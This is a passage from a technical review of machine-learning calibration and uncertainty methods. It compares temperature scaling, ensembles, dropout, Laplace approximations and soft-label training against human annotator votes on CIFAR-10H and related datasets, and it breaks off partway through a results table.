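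### One vote per item is enough

Fitting to votes doesn't require fifty annotators per image. When Tao and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10H calibration image a single label drawn at random from its votes, the ResNet-50's temperature averaged 3.17 over five repetitions, compared with 3.18 for the full label distributions. ECE was 1.53% instead of 1.51%. Across all eight combinations of dataset and network they tested, the two ECEs differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

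This follows because the expected log loss on a random vote equals the cross-entropy against the votes. One vote gives little information about one image, but 5,000 votes are plenty for estimating a single number. The label must come from a randomly chosen annotator, and having one vote per item doesn't help measure the entropy floor or identify disputed items.

For datasets with only plurality labels, Tao and colleagues suggest taking the average probability that the network does not give to the plurality label, and spreading that much of each label evenly over all the classes before fitting the temperature. For the ResNet-50, this gave a temperature of 3.08 and an ECE of 1.57%, nearly the same as fitting to the votes. But the method depends on the network's uncertainty being a good guide to human disagreement. On one set of skin images, it gave a temperature of 3.98, compared with 2.68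 from the votes, and most of the benefit disappeared.

### Simulated dermatologists

The votes for those skin images were simulated, because Tao and colleagues had no individual readings for their two medical datasets. They simulated nine annotators per image for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST. In ISIC 2019, the chance of each vote depended only on the consensus diagnosis. Each vote on a melanoma had a 73% chance of being for melanoma and a 14% chance of being for a harmless mole, however hard the image was to diagnose.

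The improvements were large. On DermaMNIST, a ResNet-18's ECE fell from 22.25% with the plurality temperature to 5.13% with the vote temperature. This shows that the method can recover from the kind of disagreement the researchers simulated, but it is weak evidence about real dermatologists, who disagree much more about some melanomas than others. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and name two chest X-ray datasets with several real readings per image that could replace the simulation.

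The votes can also give a misleading measure of calibration when a biopsy can settle the diagnosis. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) covers cases where a true label exists and annotators sometimes get it wrong. If annotators err 10% of the time on a two-class task, and a classifier is right on 90% of the items where its confidence is 0.9, it will match an annotator on only 82% of those items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A perfectly calibrated classifier therefore looks eight points overconfident when measured against the annotator's labels. Taking a majority vote does not in general remove this bias.

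### Corrections that can change the answer

A single temperature treats all classes alike. Dirichlet calibration is more flexible because it multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant for each class, so it can, for example, move some probability from cat to dog. For ten classes, it fits 110 numbers instead of one. When fitted to the votes, it lowered the ResNet-50's cross-entropy on CIFAR-10H to 0.271, from 0.293 with a temperature fitted to the votes. When fitted to plurality labels, it gave 0.395, worse than the 0.363 from a temperature fitted to the same labels. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that the calibration labels matter more than the flexibility of the correction, and the comparison supports them.

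But multiplying the logits by a full matrix can change which class comes first. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that preserves the top-1 class for every possible input. When Guo and colleagues applied a full matrix to their CIFAR-100 network, its error rate rose from 27.83% to 38.77%, probably because a matrix for 100 classes has about 10,000 parameters to fit. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a similar network's error rate rose only from 6.21% to 6.42%.

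Tao and colleagues give no accuracies after Dirichlet calibration. With ten classes and 5,000 calibration images, the change in accuracy is probably small, and it could be in either direction. An accuracy of 97.3% is therefore guaranteed for the 0.293 result but not for the 0.271 result. Anyone who calibrates with a matrix, a separate temperature for each class or a binning method has to measure accuracy again afterwards.

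## Comparing uncertainty methods on data with repeated labels

Recalibration adjusts the probabilities of a trained network, whereas uncertainty methods change how the probabilities are computed, usually by averaging the predictions of several networks or of many altered copies of one network. These methods can change the top-1 class as well as the spread of the predicted distribution, so they can improve accuracy, cross-entropy, both or neither.

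### How the methods produce probabilities

The baseline is one network with a softmax. Training on one label per item rewards it for giving nearly all the probability to one class, so it tends to be overconfident on items that annotators label differently.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained separately from different random starting weights. For each item, it averages their predicted distributions. The networks make partly different mistakes, so averaging corrects some top-1 predictions. It also spreads probability more widely where the networks disagree.

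Averaging has a guaranteed benefit for cross-entropy. The function −ln x is convex, so for M members with predictions q_1 to q_M,

−Σ_k p_k ln((1/M) Σ_m q_m(k)) ≤ (1/M) Σ_m (−Σ_k p_k ln q_m(k))

The ensemble's cross-entropy on an item is never higher than the average of its members' cross-entropies, however people voted, but its accuracy can be lower than their average accuracy. Suppose that everybody chose the same one of two classes, and three members give that class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Two of the three members are right, but their average probability is 0.40, so the ensemble is wrong. Its cross-entropy is still lower, at 0.916 compared with an average of 1.166 for the members.

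Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs each item through the network about 20 times, and averages the results.

The Laplace approximation treats the trained weights as the most probable of many possible settings. It fits a Gaussian distribution around them that is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the training loss and narrow where the loss rises quickly. It then draws sets of weights from this distribution and averages their predictions. People often apply it only to the last layer to save computation.

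The convexity argument also covers dropout and Laplace, but it compares the averaged prediction with that of a typical altered copy of the network, and the copies can be much worse than the original. In *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, David varied the amount of noise in a network's weights on CIFAR-100. Raising the noise scale from 2 to 4 left accuracy at about 74% and lowered the log loss from 0.988 to 0.955. At a scale of 20, accuracy fell to 38.7% and the log loss rose to 2.551.

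An evidential network estimates uncertainty in a single pass. It outputs a positive number for each class, representing an amount of evidence, and the class's predicted probability is its share of the total. Outputs of 2 and 2 give the same probabilities as 200 and 200, but the smaller total indicates little evidence for the 50–50 prediction.

David's main comparison on CIFAR-100 shows what several of these methods do to both scores. Each image has one official label, so the log loss is hard-label cross-entropy:

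| Method | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.3% | 1.040 |
| The same network after temperature scaling | 74.3% | 0.960 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 74.2% | 0.953 |
| Last-layer Laplace (linearised) | 73.9% | 1.492 |
| Tubular Laplace | 74.4% | 0.951 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 0.805 |

Tubular Laplace is David's own method. It adds noise around a path of nearby networks instead of around a single one.

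Only the ensemble changes accuracy much. The other methods mostly change how widely the probability is spread, and ordinary Laplace spreads it far too widely here. When David chose its width by the log loss on held-out images, the narrowest option available was always best, and it reproduced the original network almost exactly. Temperature scaling comes close to dropout and tubular Laplace with one extra parameter.

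### Ambiguity and ignorance

A prediction of 0.5 for dog and 0.5 for deer can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the item, because people disagree about its label and more training data would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the classifier has learned, which more training data could reduce.

Methods that produce several predictions can estimate the two separately. If q̄ is the average of the members' predictions,

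H(q̄) = average H(q_m) + average KL(q_m‖q̄)

The members' average entropy is the aleatoric estimate, and their average divergence from q̄ is the epistemic estimate. If two members both predict 50–50, the total is 0.693, all of it aleatoric. If one predicts 99–1 and the other 1–99, the total is again 0.693, but 0.637 of it is epistemic.

The entropy of the votes measures how much people disagree, so it can be used to check the aleatoric estimate directly. Votes don't measure ignorance itself, but they can be used to measure how much it increases the loss. Under log loss, the increase is the regret KL(p‖q), the part of the cross-entropy above the entropy floor. Under 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, it is the drop in expected accuracy against a random annotator's label from not choosing the plurality label.

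Paplhám and colleagues use this to test epistemic estimates. In a Bayesian model, the epistemic estimate above is the model's expected regret, averaged over the posterior distribution of its weights. The votes give its actual regret. The two can differ greatly when all members of an ensemble make the same mistake. An ensemble of five copies of classifier B from the opening example would have an epistemic estimate of zero on the deer photograph, but a regret of 0.484.

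The regret falls with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should. Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large random samples of CIFAR-10 and compared their predictions with the CIFAR-10H votes, whose entropy was the same throughout. The average log-loss regret was 2.19 with 2,000 labels and 0.59 with 10,000. A network trained on 45,000 labels, with a different training recipe, had a regret of 0.34.

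But regret includes more than ignorance due to missing data. It also includes errors from a network that is too simple or badly trained, as Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge. A small crowd adds further error because the observed vote shares differ from the true ones. On an item that splits evenly between two classes, even a perfect prediction has an apparent regret of about 0.01 with 50 voters and about 0.1 with five. Unanimous items have almost none of this error, so with few votes, some of the ambiguity looks like regret.

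### Fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H

Paplhám and colleagues scored fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, eight other image datasets that Schmarje and colleagues had assembled, and a dataset of guessed ages. On CIFAR-10H, every method used an 18-layer ResNet trained on one label per image. The researchers repeated each training run three times.

Their main test concerns which predictions to withhold. It has four steps:

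1. Sort the images by the method's epistemic estimate, lowest first.
2. Keep only the first image and record its regret.
3. Add the images one at a time, recording the average regret of those kept so far.
4. Average all the recorded values.

The result is the area under the regret–coverage curve, or regret area. Take four images with log-loss regrets of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80. If the method keeps them in that order, the recorded values are 0.020, 0.035, 0.057 and 0.243, and the area is 0.089. In the opposite order, the area is 0.452. The mean KL divergence is 0.243 in both orders, and the cross-entropy, which adds the floor, is also the same in both. The regret area therefore depends on both the size of the regrets and how well the method ranks them.

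A normalised version removes the size. It is 0 for the best possible order and 1 for a random one, whatever the average regret. The table gives both versions for nine of the fourteen methods, with ranks in brackets:

| Method | Plurality accuracy | Regret area | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 95.9% (1) | 0.136 (3) | 0.478 (8) |
| DDU | 95.2% (2) | 0.156 (4) | 0.438 (5) |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 94.9% (3) | 0.197 (9) | 0.540 (10) |
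| Last-layer Laplace | 94.8% (4) | 0.191 (7) | 0.476 (7) |
| NatPN | 94.7% (6) | 0.514 (13) | 1.858 (14) |
| SNGP | 94.6% (7) | 0.122 (2) | 0.370 (3) |
| Evidential | 90.3% (12) | 0.814 (14) | 0.153 (1) |
| SWAG | 90.0% (13) | 0.112 (1) | 0.246 (2) |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 89.1% (14) | 0.175 (6) | 0.375 (4) |

DDU, SNGP and NatPN are designed to give less certain predictions on images unlike the training data. SWAG continues training at a constant learning rate, fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights it passes through, and averages the predictions made with weights sampled from that distribution. The mean-field network learns a separate mean and variance for each weight.

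Dropout at a rate of 0.1 ranks third on accuracy and ninth on regret area, while SWAG ranks thirteenth on accuracy and first on regret area. Across the fourteen methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and regret area is 0.18, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. With so few methods, a correlation below about 0.53 could easily be due to chance. Dropout, Laplace, NatPN and SNGP are within 0.3 points of each other on accuracy, but NatPN's regret area is more than four times SNGP's.

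Not all of this is a disagreement between accuracy and cross-entropy. The area for dropout at 0.1 is 0.197, but its mean KL divergence is 0.336, which puts its cross-entropy at about 0.51. A random order has an expected area equal to the mean KL divergence, so the normalised area n satisfies

mean KL = best area + (area − best area)/n

The best area must lie between zero and the method's own area. The deep ensemble's mean KL divergence is therefore at most about 0.284, so the ensemble beats dropout on both accuracy and cross-entropy. For SNGP the limit is about 0.328, so its cross-entropy is probably lower than dropout's. That would be a rank reversal, because SNGP is less accurate than dropout, though by only 0.3 points. SWAG's mean KL divergence could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.46. SWAG may have come first because it ranked its errors well, and its probabilities may be no better than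 dropout's.

The evidential network has the best normalised area and the worst unnormalised one. It sorts images by regret well, but its regret is high even on the images it ranks as safest, which suggests underconfidence. Assigning a probability of only 0.45 to the right class of a unanimous image gives a regret of 0.80, about the same as the network's unnormalised area. Temperature scaling could probably correct much of this underconfidence without changing the network's top-1 classes.

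NatPN has the opposite problem. Its normalised area is 1.858, so its epistemic estimate sorts the images worse than chance. But its mean KL divergence could be as low as 0.28, and if it is, a user who ignored the estimate and kept every prediction would do quite well.

### Results beyond CIFAR-10H

The other eight image datasets cover subjects such as plankton, tree species and microscopy. On five of them (Benthic, MiceBone, Pig, Plankton and Treeversity#1), the deep ensemble had the lowest regret area and was first or second on accuracy. This makes it a safer choice than the CIFAR-10H ranking suggests. The exception was QualityMRI, where it came twelfth on regret area and thirteenth on accuracy. That dataset has only about 250 images outside the test set, and its regret rankings from repeated runs were unrelated.

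The method that best sorted images by regret also depended on the training labels. With one label per image, the evidential network had the lowest normalised area on seven of the eight datasets. When Paplhám and colleagues trained the same methods on the label distributions, the evidential network had the lowest area on none of the datasets, and no method had the lowest on more than three. A ranking of uncertainty methods from networks trained on plurality labels may therefore not hold for networks trained on label distributions.

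In the age dataset, APPA-REAL, several people guessed the age of each face. The prediction is a single age instead of a top-1 class, the loss is the distance in years between that age and a person's guess, and the best prediction is the median guess. Paplhám and colleagues treated the guesses as a label distribution over ages, so they could compute regret in the same way.

### Other tests of uncertainty

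Researchers usually lack repeated labels, so they judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty by how well they work in other tasks. In out-of-distribution detection, the estimate should be higher for unfamiliar kinds of image than for familiar ones. In active learning, researchers use the estimate to choose which items to label next. In selective prediction, the classifier declines to classify the items with the highest uncertainty, and the score is the average loss on the rest.

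Paplhám and colleagues ranked the methods by each task and compared the result with the ranking by normalised log-loss regret:

| Rank correlation with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | Eight image datasets (median) | Age dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection, similar images | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Out-of-distribution detection, very different images | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
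| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The medians exclude the three of eight datasets on which repeated runs gave inconsistent regret rankings. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between repeated runs was 0.93, so random variation in training does not explain the low figures.

In theory, too, out-of-distribution detection has little to do with regret. The best possible detector compares how common an image is in the unfamiliar set with how common it is in the familiar one, without using the labels. A network can predict the votes well on an unusual image and badly on an ordinary one. With training on label distributions, DDU had the highest average detection score across the eight image datasets but ranked fourteenth out of fifteen on normalised regret.

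The images with the most regret are not necessarily the most useful ones to label in active learning, which is a more surprising mismatch. Paplhám and colleagues chose images to label by their true regret, calculated from the votes. On the real image datasets, choosing them by a standard score from the same network led to higher average accuracy in 79 of 81 comparisons. A label is useful if it improves predictions on many other images, and an image with high regret may be too unusual for that.

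Selective prediction is different because the expected log loss includes the regret. On CIFAR-10H, regret makes up 69% of that loss for a typical method, and sorting the images by that loss gives nearly the same order as sorting them by regret. The two rankings of methods agree mainly because ambiguity contributes little to the loss.

Expected log loss and regret can rank individual images differently. Suppose people split evenly between cat and dog on one image, and the classifier predicts exactly 50–50. The expected log loss is 0.69, but the regret is zero. On another image, everyone chooses cat and the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.55, so the loss and the regret are both 0.60. In selective prediction, the classifier should abstain on the evenly split image first, but in a test of regret it should abstain on the unanimous one first.

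On Treeversity#6, this difference affected the ranking of methods. With one label per image, the correlation between the selective-prediction and regret rankings was 0.98. After training on label distributions, regret was only 23% of the total loss and the correlation fell to 0.25, although rankings from repeated runs still correlated at 0.82. As classifiers get better at predicting votes, selective prediction becomes a poorer substitute for measuring regret.

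Paplhám and colleagues also prove that anyone who wants to limit both total loss and regret should decline items according to a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with at least half of the weight on the epistemic part. This is a good reason in principle to estimate the two separately, but combining the estimates helped very little in practice. On Treeversity#6, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates was typically only 9% closer to the optimum than its best single estimate, and on Pig only 4%.

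On CIFAR-10H, the regret ranking under log loss had a correlation of only 0.44 with the ranking under 0/1 loss, so a method that identifies badly predicted probabilities may not identify wrong top-1 classes.

### Measuring the match to the votes directly

David provides a simpler comparison on CIFAR-10H, with no sorting of images. The study trained ResNet-18 networks on single labels, used no votes for training or tuning, and then calculated the average KL divergence from the votes. The ensemble had five members and dropout used 25 passes. The last two columns compare the entropy of the predictions with that of the votes:

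| Method | KL divergence | Brier score | Average entropy minus the crowd's | Correlation with the crowd's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.382 | 0.086 | −0.069 | 0.28 |
| SWAG, diagonal version | 0.389 | 0.085 | −0.072 | 0.28 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.303 | 0.077 | −0.026 | 0.33 |
| Tubular Laplace | 0.294 | 0.078 | +0.024 | 0.35 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.284 | 0.063 | −0.025 | 0.35 |

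The ensemble is best on both KL divergence and the Brier score. Dropout achieves most of the ensemble's improvement in KL divergence with a single trained network. The comparison doesn't include accuracy, so it cannot show a rank reversal by itself. But dropout barely changed accuracy in David's CIFAR-100 test, so most of its improvement here probably comes from less extreme probabilities.

SWAG ranked first on the regret area in Paplhám and colleagues' experiment, but here it does slightly worse than the single network, at least partly because the training settings differed. Paplhám and colleagues continued training for 40 epochs with a learning rate of 0.05, and their SWAG had only 90% accuracy. David used 10 epochs and a learning rate of 0.001, so the weights had much less opportunity to move away from the original network. Papers that name an uncertainty method without giving its settings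 omit much of what determines its score.

Average entropy can also mislead about how well a method matches human uncertainty. Tubular Laplace comes closest to the crowd's average entropy, exceeding it by only 0.024. David also gives results for the 5,607 images with split votes, and the figures for the unanimous images can be calculated from these. The method's entropy is 0.035 too low on split images and about 0.10 too high on unanimous ones, so the errors nearly cancel in the average. Split images make up 56% of the dataset but account for about 91% of the single network's total KL divergence.

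The CIFAR-10H table lacks a useful baseline, a single network with temperature scaling. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, even a temperature fitted to plurality labels reduced a ResNet-50's KL divergence to about 0.19. David's five-network ensemble reached 0.284. The networks and training recipes differ, so these figures do not prove that recalibration beats an ensemble, but they show that a comparison of uncertainty methods should first recalibrate every method in the same way. Otherwise, a method can score best just by correcting overconfidence that temperature scaling would have fixed.

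The training objective can also affect how closely a network's predictions match human votes. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks that differed only in how much they learned to model the images as well as the labels. Networks trained on a mixture of the two objectives had lower cross-entropy against the CIFAR-10H votes than a network trained only to classify.

In an earlier test on language, *Distributed NLI* (Zhou, Nie and Bansal, 2022) had models predict the distribution of human judgments on sentence pairs. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles both predicted it better than a plain softmax. Dropout did reasonably well without any vote data, and recalibration on examples with repeated labels improved the predictions further. Even the best results were far from the estimated human limit. The models are old, but the finding that a few repeated labels help agrees with the later work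 on temperature scaling.

### Unanimous models and divided people

Another way to test uncertainty is to check whether models disagree with each other on the same images that people disagree on. Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight image classifiers from three families on single labels, then tested them on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of faces for which up to ten people chose one of eight expressions.

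On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight models predicted the same class although people's votes were split. On FER+ the figure was 33.5%. Singh and Pakrashi consider these cases a critical failure, because a system that relies on agreement between models would not send these images to a person. Accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because most of the models were wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 such images in CIFAR-10H.

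The 50.4% figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because eight models that all predicted the vote shares exactly would do even worse on this measure. Apart from ties, they would all have the same top-1 class on every image, including the 64.4% that divided people.

The comparison also uses eight models but about 51 people. If each person has a 95% chance of choosing the most popular class, a group of eight will be unanimous 66% of the time and a group of 51 only 7% of the time.

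The correlations are better evidence, because they use the whole predicted distribution. For individual models, the rank correlation between prediction entropy and vote entropy ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropies of all eight models raised it only to 0.36 and 0.57. More accurate models did not always have higher correlations. The small and large versions of MobileNetV3 had accuracies of 92.95% and 95.10% on CIFAR-10H, but almost identical correlations of 0.346 and 0.347.

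These correlations partly reflect noise in the votes. On an easy image, one careless click can raise the entropy from zero to a small positive value, and no classifier could predict that click. Even a perfect predictor of the true distribution would have a correlation below 1. Still, a confidence threshold did little to exclude ambiguous images. On the 84% of CIFAR-10H images where the models' average confidence was above 0.95, the normalised entropy of people's labels averaged 0.057, compared with 0.075 for all images.

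Singh and Pakrashi left dropout and deep ensembles for later work. David's results suggest that these methods would help only a little. Dropout raised the correlation with the crowd's entropy from 0.28 to about 0.33, and deep ensembles raised it to about 0.35, although David used a different type of correlation from Singh and Pakrashi.

### Choosing a method for a use

If a system must give one answer for every item, only the top-1 class matters, and a deep ensemble is the best-supported choice. It had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-100, though it requires training several networks. Adding dropout or a Laplace approximation to an existing network leaves its top-1 classes mostly unchanged, so a better cross-entropy from either method is no reason to expect fewer mistakes.

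A system that can abstain also needs to rank its own answers, and the total uncertainty usually ranks them better than the epistemic estimate. When Paplhám and colleagues scored selective prediction on CIFAR-10H under 0/1 loss, the normalised area (lower is better) for last-layer Laplace was 0.98 with the epistemic estimate and 0.32 with the total. For the deep ensemble, the figures were 0.62 and 0.28. Under this loss, the epistemic estimate is zero whenever all the sampled networks predict the same top-1 class, so most images are probably tied at zero.

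The normalised area can mislead here because it does not account for a classifier's error rate before any abstentions. The evidential network had the best area, 0.19, but was wrong on 9.7% of images by the plurality label, compared with 4.1% for the ensemble. Even if it abstained on 5% of the images and would have been wrong on every one of them, it would still be wrong on about 4.9% of the rest, more than the ensemble's error rate without abstentions. The error rate among accepted items, at the abstention rate the system will use, is therefore the right comparison.

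The choice of criterion also depends on what happens to the declined items. If an expert or a test such as a biopsy can settle them, the system should decline contested items as well as badly predicted ones. But if they just go to one more annotator, declining an item gains nothing when the classifier has correctly predicted its 50–50 split, so regret is the better criterion.

Cross-entropy against the votes is the most relevant of these scores when a later decision will use the probabilities and its threshold is unknown or varies between users. The ensemble had the best cross-entropy in David's test. A recalibrated single network takes less compute and may do nearly as well or better. Someone with a few thousand items and one random vote on each can fit a temperature to both the ensemble and the single network, then compare them on separate items with votes.

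## Training on votes and training on plurality labels

Most of the networks in the uncertainty comparisons learned from one label per item. Researchers who have votes for their training items can train on the distribution of those votes instead, which is called soft-label training.

### What the target changes

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss on the training items. If the target gives class k a share t_k, the loss on an item is −Σ t_k ln q_k. A single label is a target that gives one class a share of 1 and every other class 0. In soft-label training, t is the label distribution p, so the training loss has the same formula as the test cross-entropy against the votes.

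The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of class k is q_k − t_k. Training lowers the logit if the derivative is positive and raises it if the derivative is negative. Classifier A from the opening example gave dog, deer and horse probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so its derivatives on the deer photograph would be:

| Target | Dog | Deer | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes (33–13–4) | 0.005 | −0.015 | 0.010 |
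| Plurality label (dog) | −0.335 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Official label (deer) | 0.665 | −0.755 | 0.090 |

A's probabilities for this photograph already nearly match the votes, so training on the votes would barely change them. Training on the plurality label would instead keep raising the probability of dog towards 1.

If a network has unlimited training data and can fit any pattern, it learns the true distribution of votes from soft labels, because cross-entropy is strictly proper. Its top-1 class is then the most popular class on every item. Training on plurality labels produces the same top-1 classes, usually with higher probabilities, so the two networks have equal accuracy and differ only in cross-entropy.

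Because a real network can't tell all items apart, training on votes and training on plurality labels can lead to different top-1 classes. Suppose a network gives the same prediction for every picture in a group. On 60% of the pictures, cat beats dog by 51 votes to 49, and on the other 40% every annotator chose dog. Cat is the plurality label on most of the pictures, so a network trained on plurality labels predicts cat. But dog got 69.4% of all the votes, so a network trained on votes predicts dog. The network trained on votes has a lower plurality accuracy than the one trained on plurality labels (40% against 60%) but a higher random-annotator accuracy (69.4% against 30.6%).

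Training on votes can also improve accuracy. When an item's votes are nearly tied, chance largely decides its plurality label, so a network trained on such labels partly fits noise. This matters most when there are few training items.

### Training from scratch on CIFAR-10H

Peterson and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10H votes mainly to test soft-label training. They trained eight types of convolutional network, including VGG, ResNet, PyramidNet and Shake-Shake, separately on the official labels and on the votes. For each combination of network type and label type, they trained ten networks, each on a different 9,000 of the 10,000 images, and averaged the results.

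CIFAR-10H covers the official test images, so the 50,000 original training images could serve as a test set. The other test sets were increasingly unlike the training data. The most distant, ImageNet-Far, counts ibexes and gazelles as deer and zebras as horses. Averages over the eight types were:

| Test set | Training target | Accuracy | Hard-label cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Official labels | 83.5% | 0.7 |
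| CIFAR-10 | Votes | 84.5% | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | Official labels | 49.4% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet-Far | Votes | 51.4% | 1.8 |

Training on votes gave better accuracy and cross-entropy, both measured against official labels, for every type of network and every test set. The two scores therefore rank the training methods the same way, but the gains differ greatly in size. Accuracy rose by one or two points, while cross-entropy fell by 29% and 38%. Most of the drop in cross-entropy came from the networks trained on votes being much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Second-best accuracy, which also depends on a network's second choice, was about 5% higher on held-out CIFAR-10H images.

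The accuracies are low because the network starts from random weights and trains on only 9,000 images. Part of the one-point gain may therefore be specific to small training sets.

### One score with two references

In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues first trained the same eight types of network on the usual 50,000 images, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on CIFAR-10H with various targets. They again used ten splits and scored the networks on the images left out. The table gives cross-entropy for PyramidNet. The last column is for CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newly collected images:

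| Fine-tuning target | Against the votes | Against official labels | Official labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Official labels | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Mixup | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Average votes of the image's class | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Votes on the image | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| One random vote, redrawn in each pass | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

Mixup blends pairs of images and their official labels in the same proportions, so it produces soft labels without any votes.

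Fine-tuning on votes instead of official labels lowers PyramidNet's cross-entropy against the votes from 0.51 to 0.28, but raises its cross-entropy against official labels from 0.11 to 0.13. Both comparisons use the same networks, images and formula, and differ only in the labels used for scoring. The ranking of the two training methods reverses in this way for seven of the eight types of network. The exception is one of the two ResNets, which scores 0.19 against official labels with either training method.

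The flip disappears on the new images, where fine-tuning on votes gives a lower cross-entropy for all eight types, even though the reference is again a single official label. This is probably because the networks make more mistakes on these images, so lower confidence reduces the cross-entropy on errors by more than it raises it on correct answers.

Training PyramidNet on only ten targets, one per class, achieves about two thirds of its improvement in cross-entropy against the votes (fourth row). Each target is the average of the votes on that class's images, so the targets reflect how often people confuse cats with dogs in general, but not which cats look like dogs. Training on each image's own votes lowers the cross-entropy by a further 0.07 to 0.09 for every type of network.

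Training on one random vote per image, redrawn in each pass through the data, works as well as training on the full label distribution, as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's identity predicts. The two methods' scores against the votes differ by at most 0.01.

The choice of reference also changes how the networks rank. Before fine-tuning, Shake-Shake had the lowest cross-entropy of the eight networks against the official labels (0.09), but only the fourth lowest against the votes (0.60). After fine-tuning on votes, it had the lowest against both, at 0.10 and 0.26. Its earlier rank against the votes therefore came from how it had been trained rather than being fixed by its architecture.

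Peterson and colleagues found that fine-tuning on votes did not reduce accuracy, but they omitted the accuracies for this experiment. They do give accuracies for a test in which they changed every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the network's loss. Under this attack, PyramidNet was right on 22% of images after fine-tuning on official labels and 19% after fine-tuning on votes, but its cross-entropies were 5.7 and 2.8. ResNext showed a similar reversal, with accuracies of 25% and 24% and cross-entropies of 4.2 and 2.7. Accuracy and cross-entropy were both measured against the official labels, so a difference in reference labels can't explain these reversals. All four cross-entropies are above 2.30, the value for assigning every class equal probability, so the networks were badly overconfident, and training on votes made them less so.

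### The most accurate methods had the worst cross-entropy

Uma and colleagues compared five training targets on three tasks in 2020: parts of speech for words from Twitter, outdoor scenes, and CIFAR-10H. Two of the targets come from models of the annotators. Dawid and Skene's model infers one label per item, while Deep Learning from Crowds (DLC) learns the annotators' mistakes and the classifier together. Accuracy is against the official label, and cross-entropy is against the votes:

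| Training target | Words: accuracy | Words: cross-entropy | Scenes: accuracy | Scenes: cross-entropy | CIFAR-10H: accuracy | CIFAR-10H: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official labels | 89.2% | 3.34 | 97.2% | 4.86 | 65.2% | 2.61 |
| Plurality labels | 77.9% | 2.58 | 80.4% | 3.07 | 65.7% | 2.63 |
| Dawid and Skene | 77.5% | 2.52 | 83.4% | 2.90 | 65.7% | 2.55 |
| DLC | 76.5% | 2.16 | 83.5% | 2.80 | 68.3% | 3.51 |
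| Votes | 80.0% | 1.67 | 84.9% | 1.64 | 66.6% | 1.11 |

The figures are averages over 30 training runs for words and scenes and 10 for CIFAR-10H. The CIFAR-10H runs used 7,000 images for training and 3,000 for testing.

On each task, the most accurate method had the highest cross-entropy. For words and scenes, the votes often differed from the official labels. Individual annotators agreed with the official label only about 68% of the time, so a network that confidently reproduces the official labels will contradict many votes. On CIFAR-10H, DLC was 1.6 points more accurate than training on votes, but its cross-entropy was more than three times as high. DLC is designed to remove the annotators' mistakes from its predictions, but cross-entropy against the votes is lower when a network predicts those mistakes.

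Classifiers trained on votes beat those trained on plurality labels on both cross-entropy and top-1 accuracy in all three tasks. The ranking reversals came from official labels and from a model that corrects the annotators, not from replacing votes with their plurality.

The differences in cross-entropy look larger than they would after recalibration. On CIFAR-10H, every method except training on votes had a cross-entropy above 2.30, the value for giving all ten classes equal probability. A very high temperature makes any prediction nearly uniform, so temperature scaling alone could have brought all of them down to about 2.30 or lower.

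How votes were converted into a target also affected the ranking. For scenes, exponentiating the vote counts gave 84.9% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for plain vote shares, the same as DLC. On CIFAR-10H, plain shares were better by 1.1 points. Uma and colleagues conclude that training on votes can beat even official labels on accuracy when each item has many votes from reliable annotators.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a survey, extended the comparison to more tasks and methods and again found that the best training method depended on the form of evaluation. According to *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022), the survey also found that no single way of making soft labels was best on every task.

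### A direct comparison with plurality labels

Singh and colleagues used plurality labels as the alternative to votes, which makes their 2025 experiments a more direct test than those with official labels. They took embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a large pretrained network represents a text or an image, and trained only a small two-layer network on top. The data were the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, 3,700 texts rated for politeness by an average of 6.7 people each (POPQUORN), and 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to include many contested ones. They repeated each training run with ten random seeds:

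| Dataset | Accuracy: plurality labels | Accuracy: votes | p-value | KL: plurality labels | KL: votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.0009 | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.95 | 0.430 | 0.361 |
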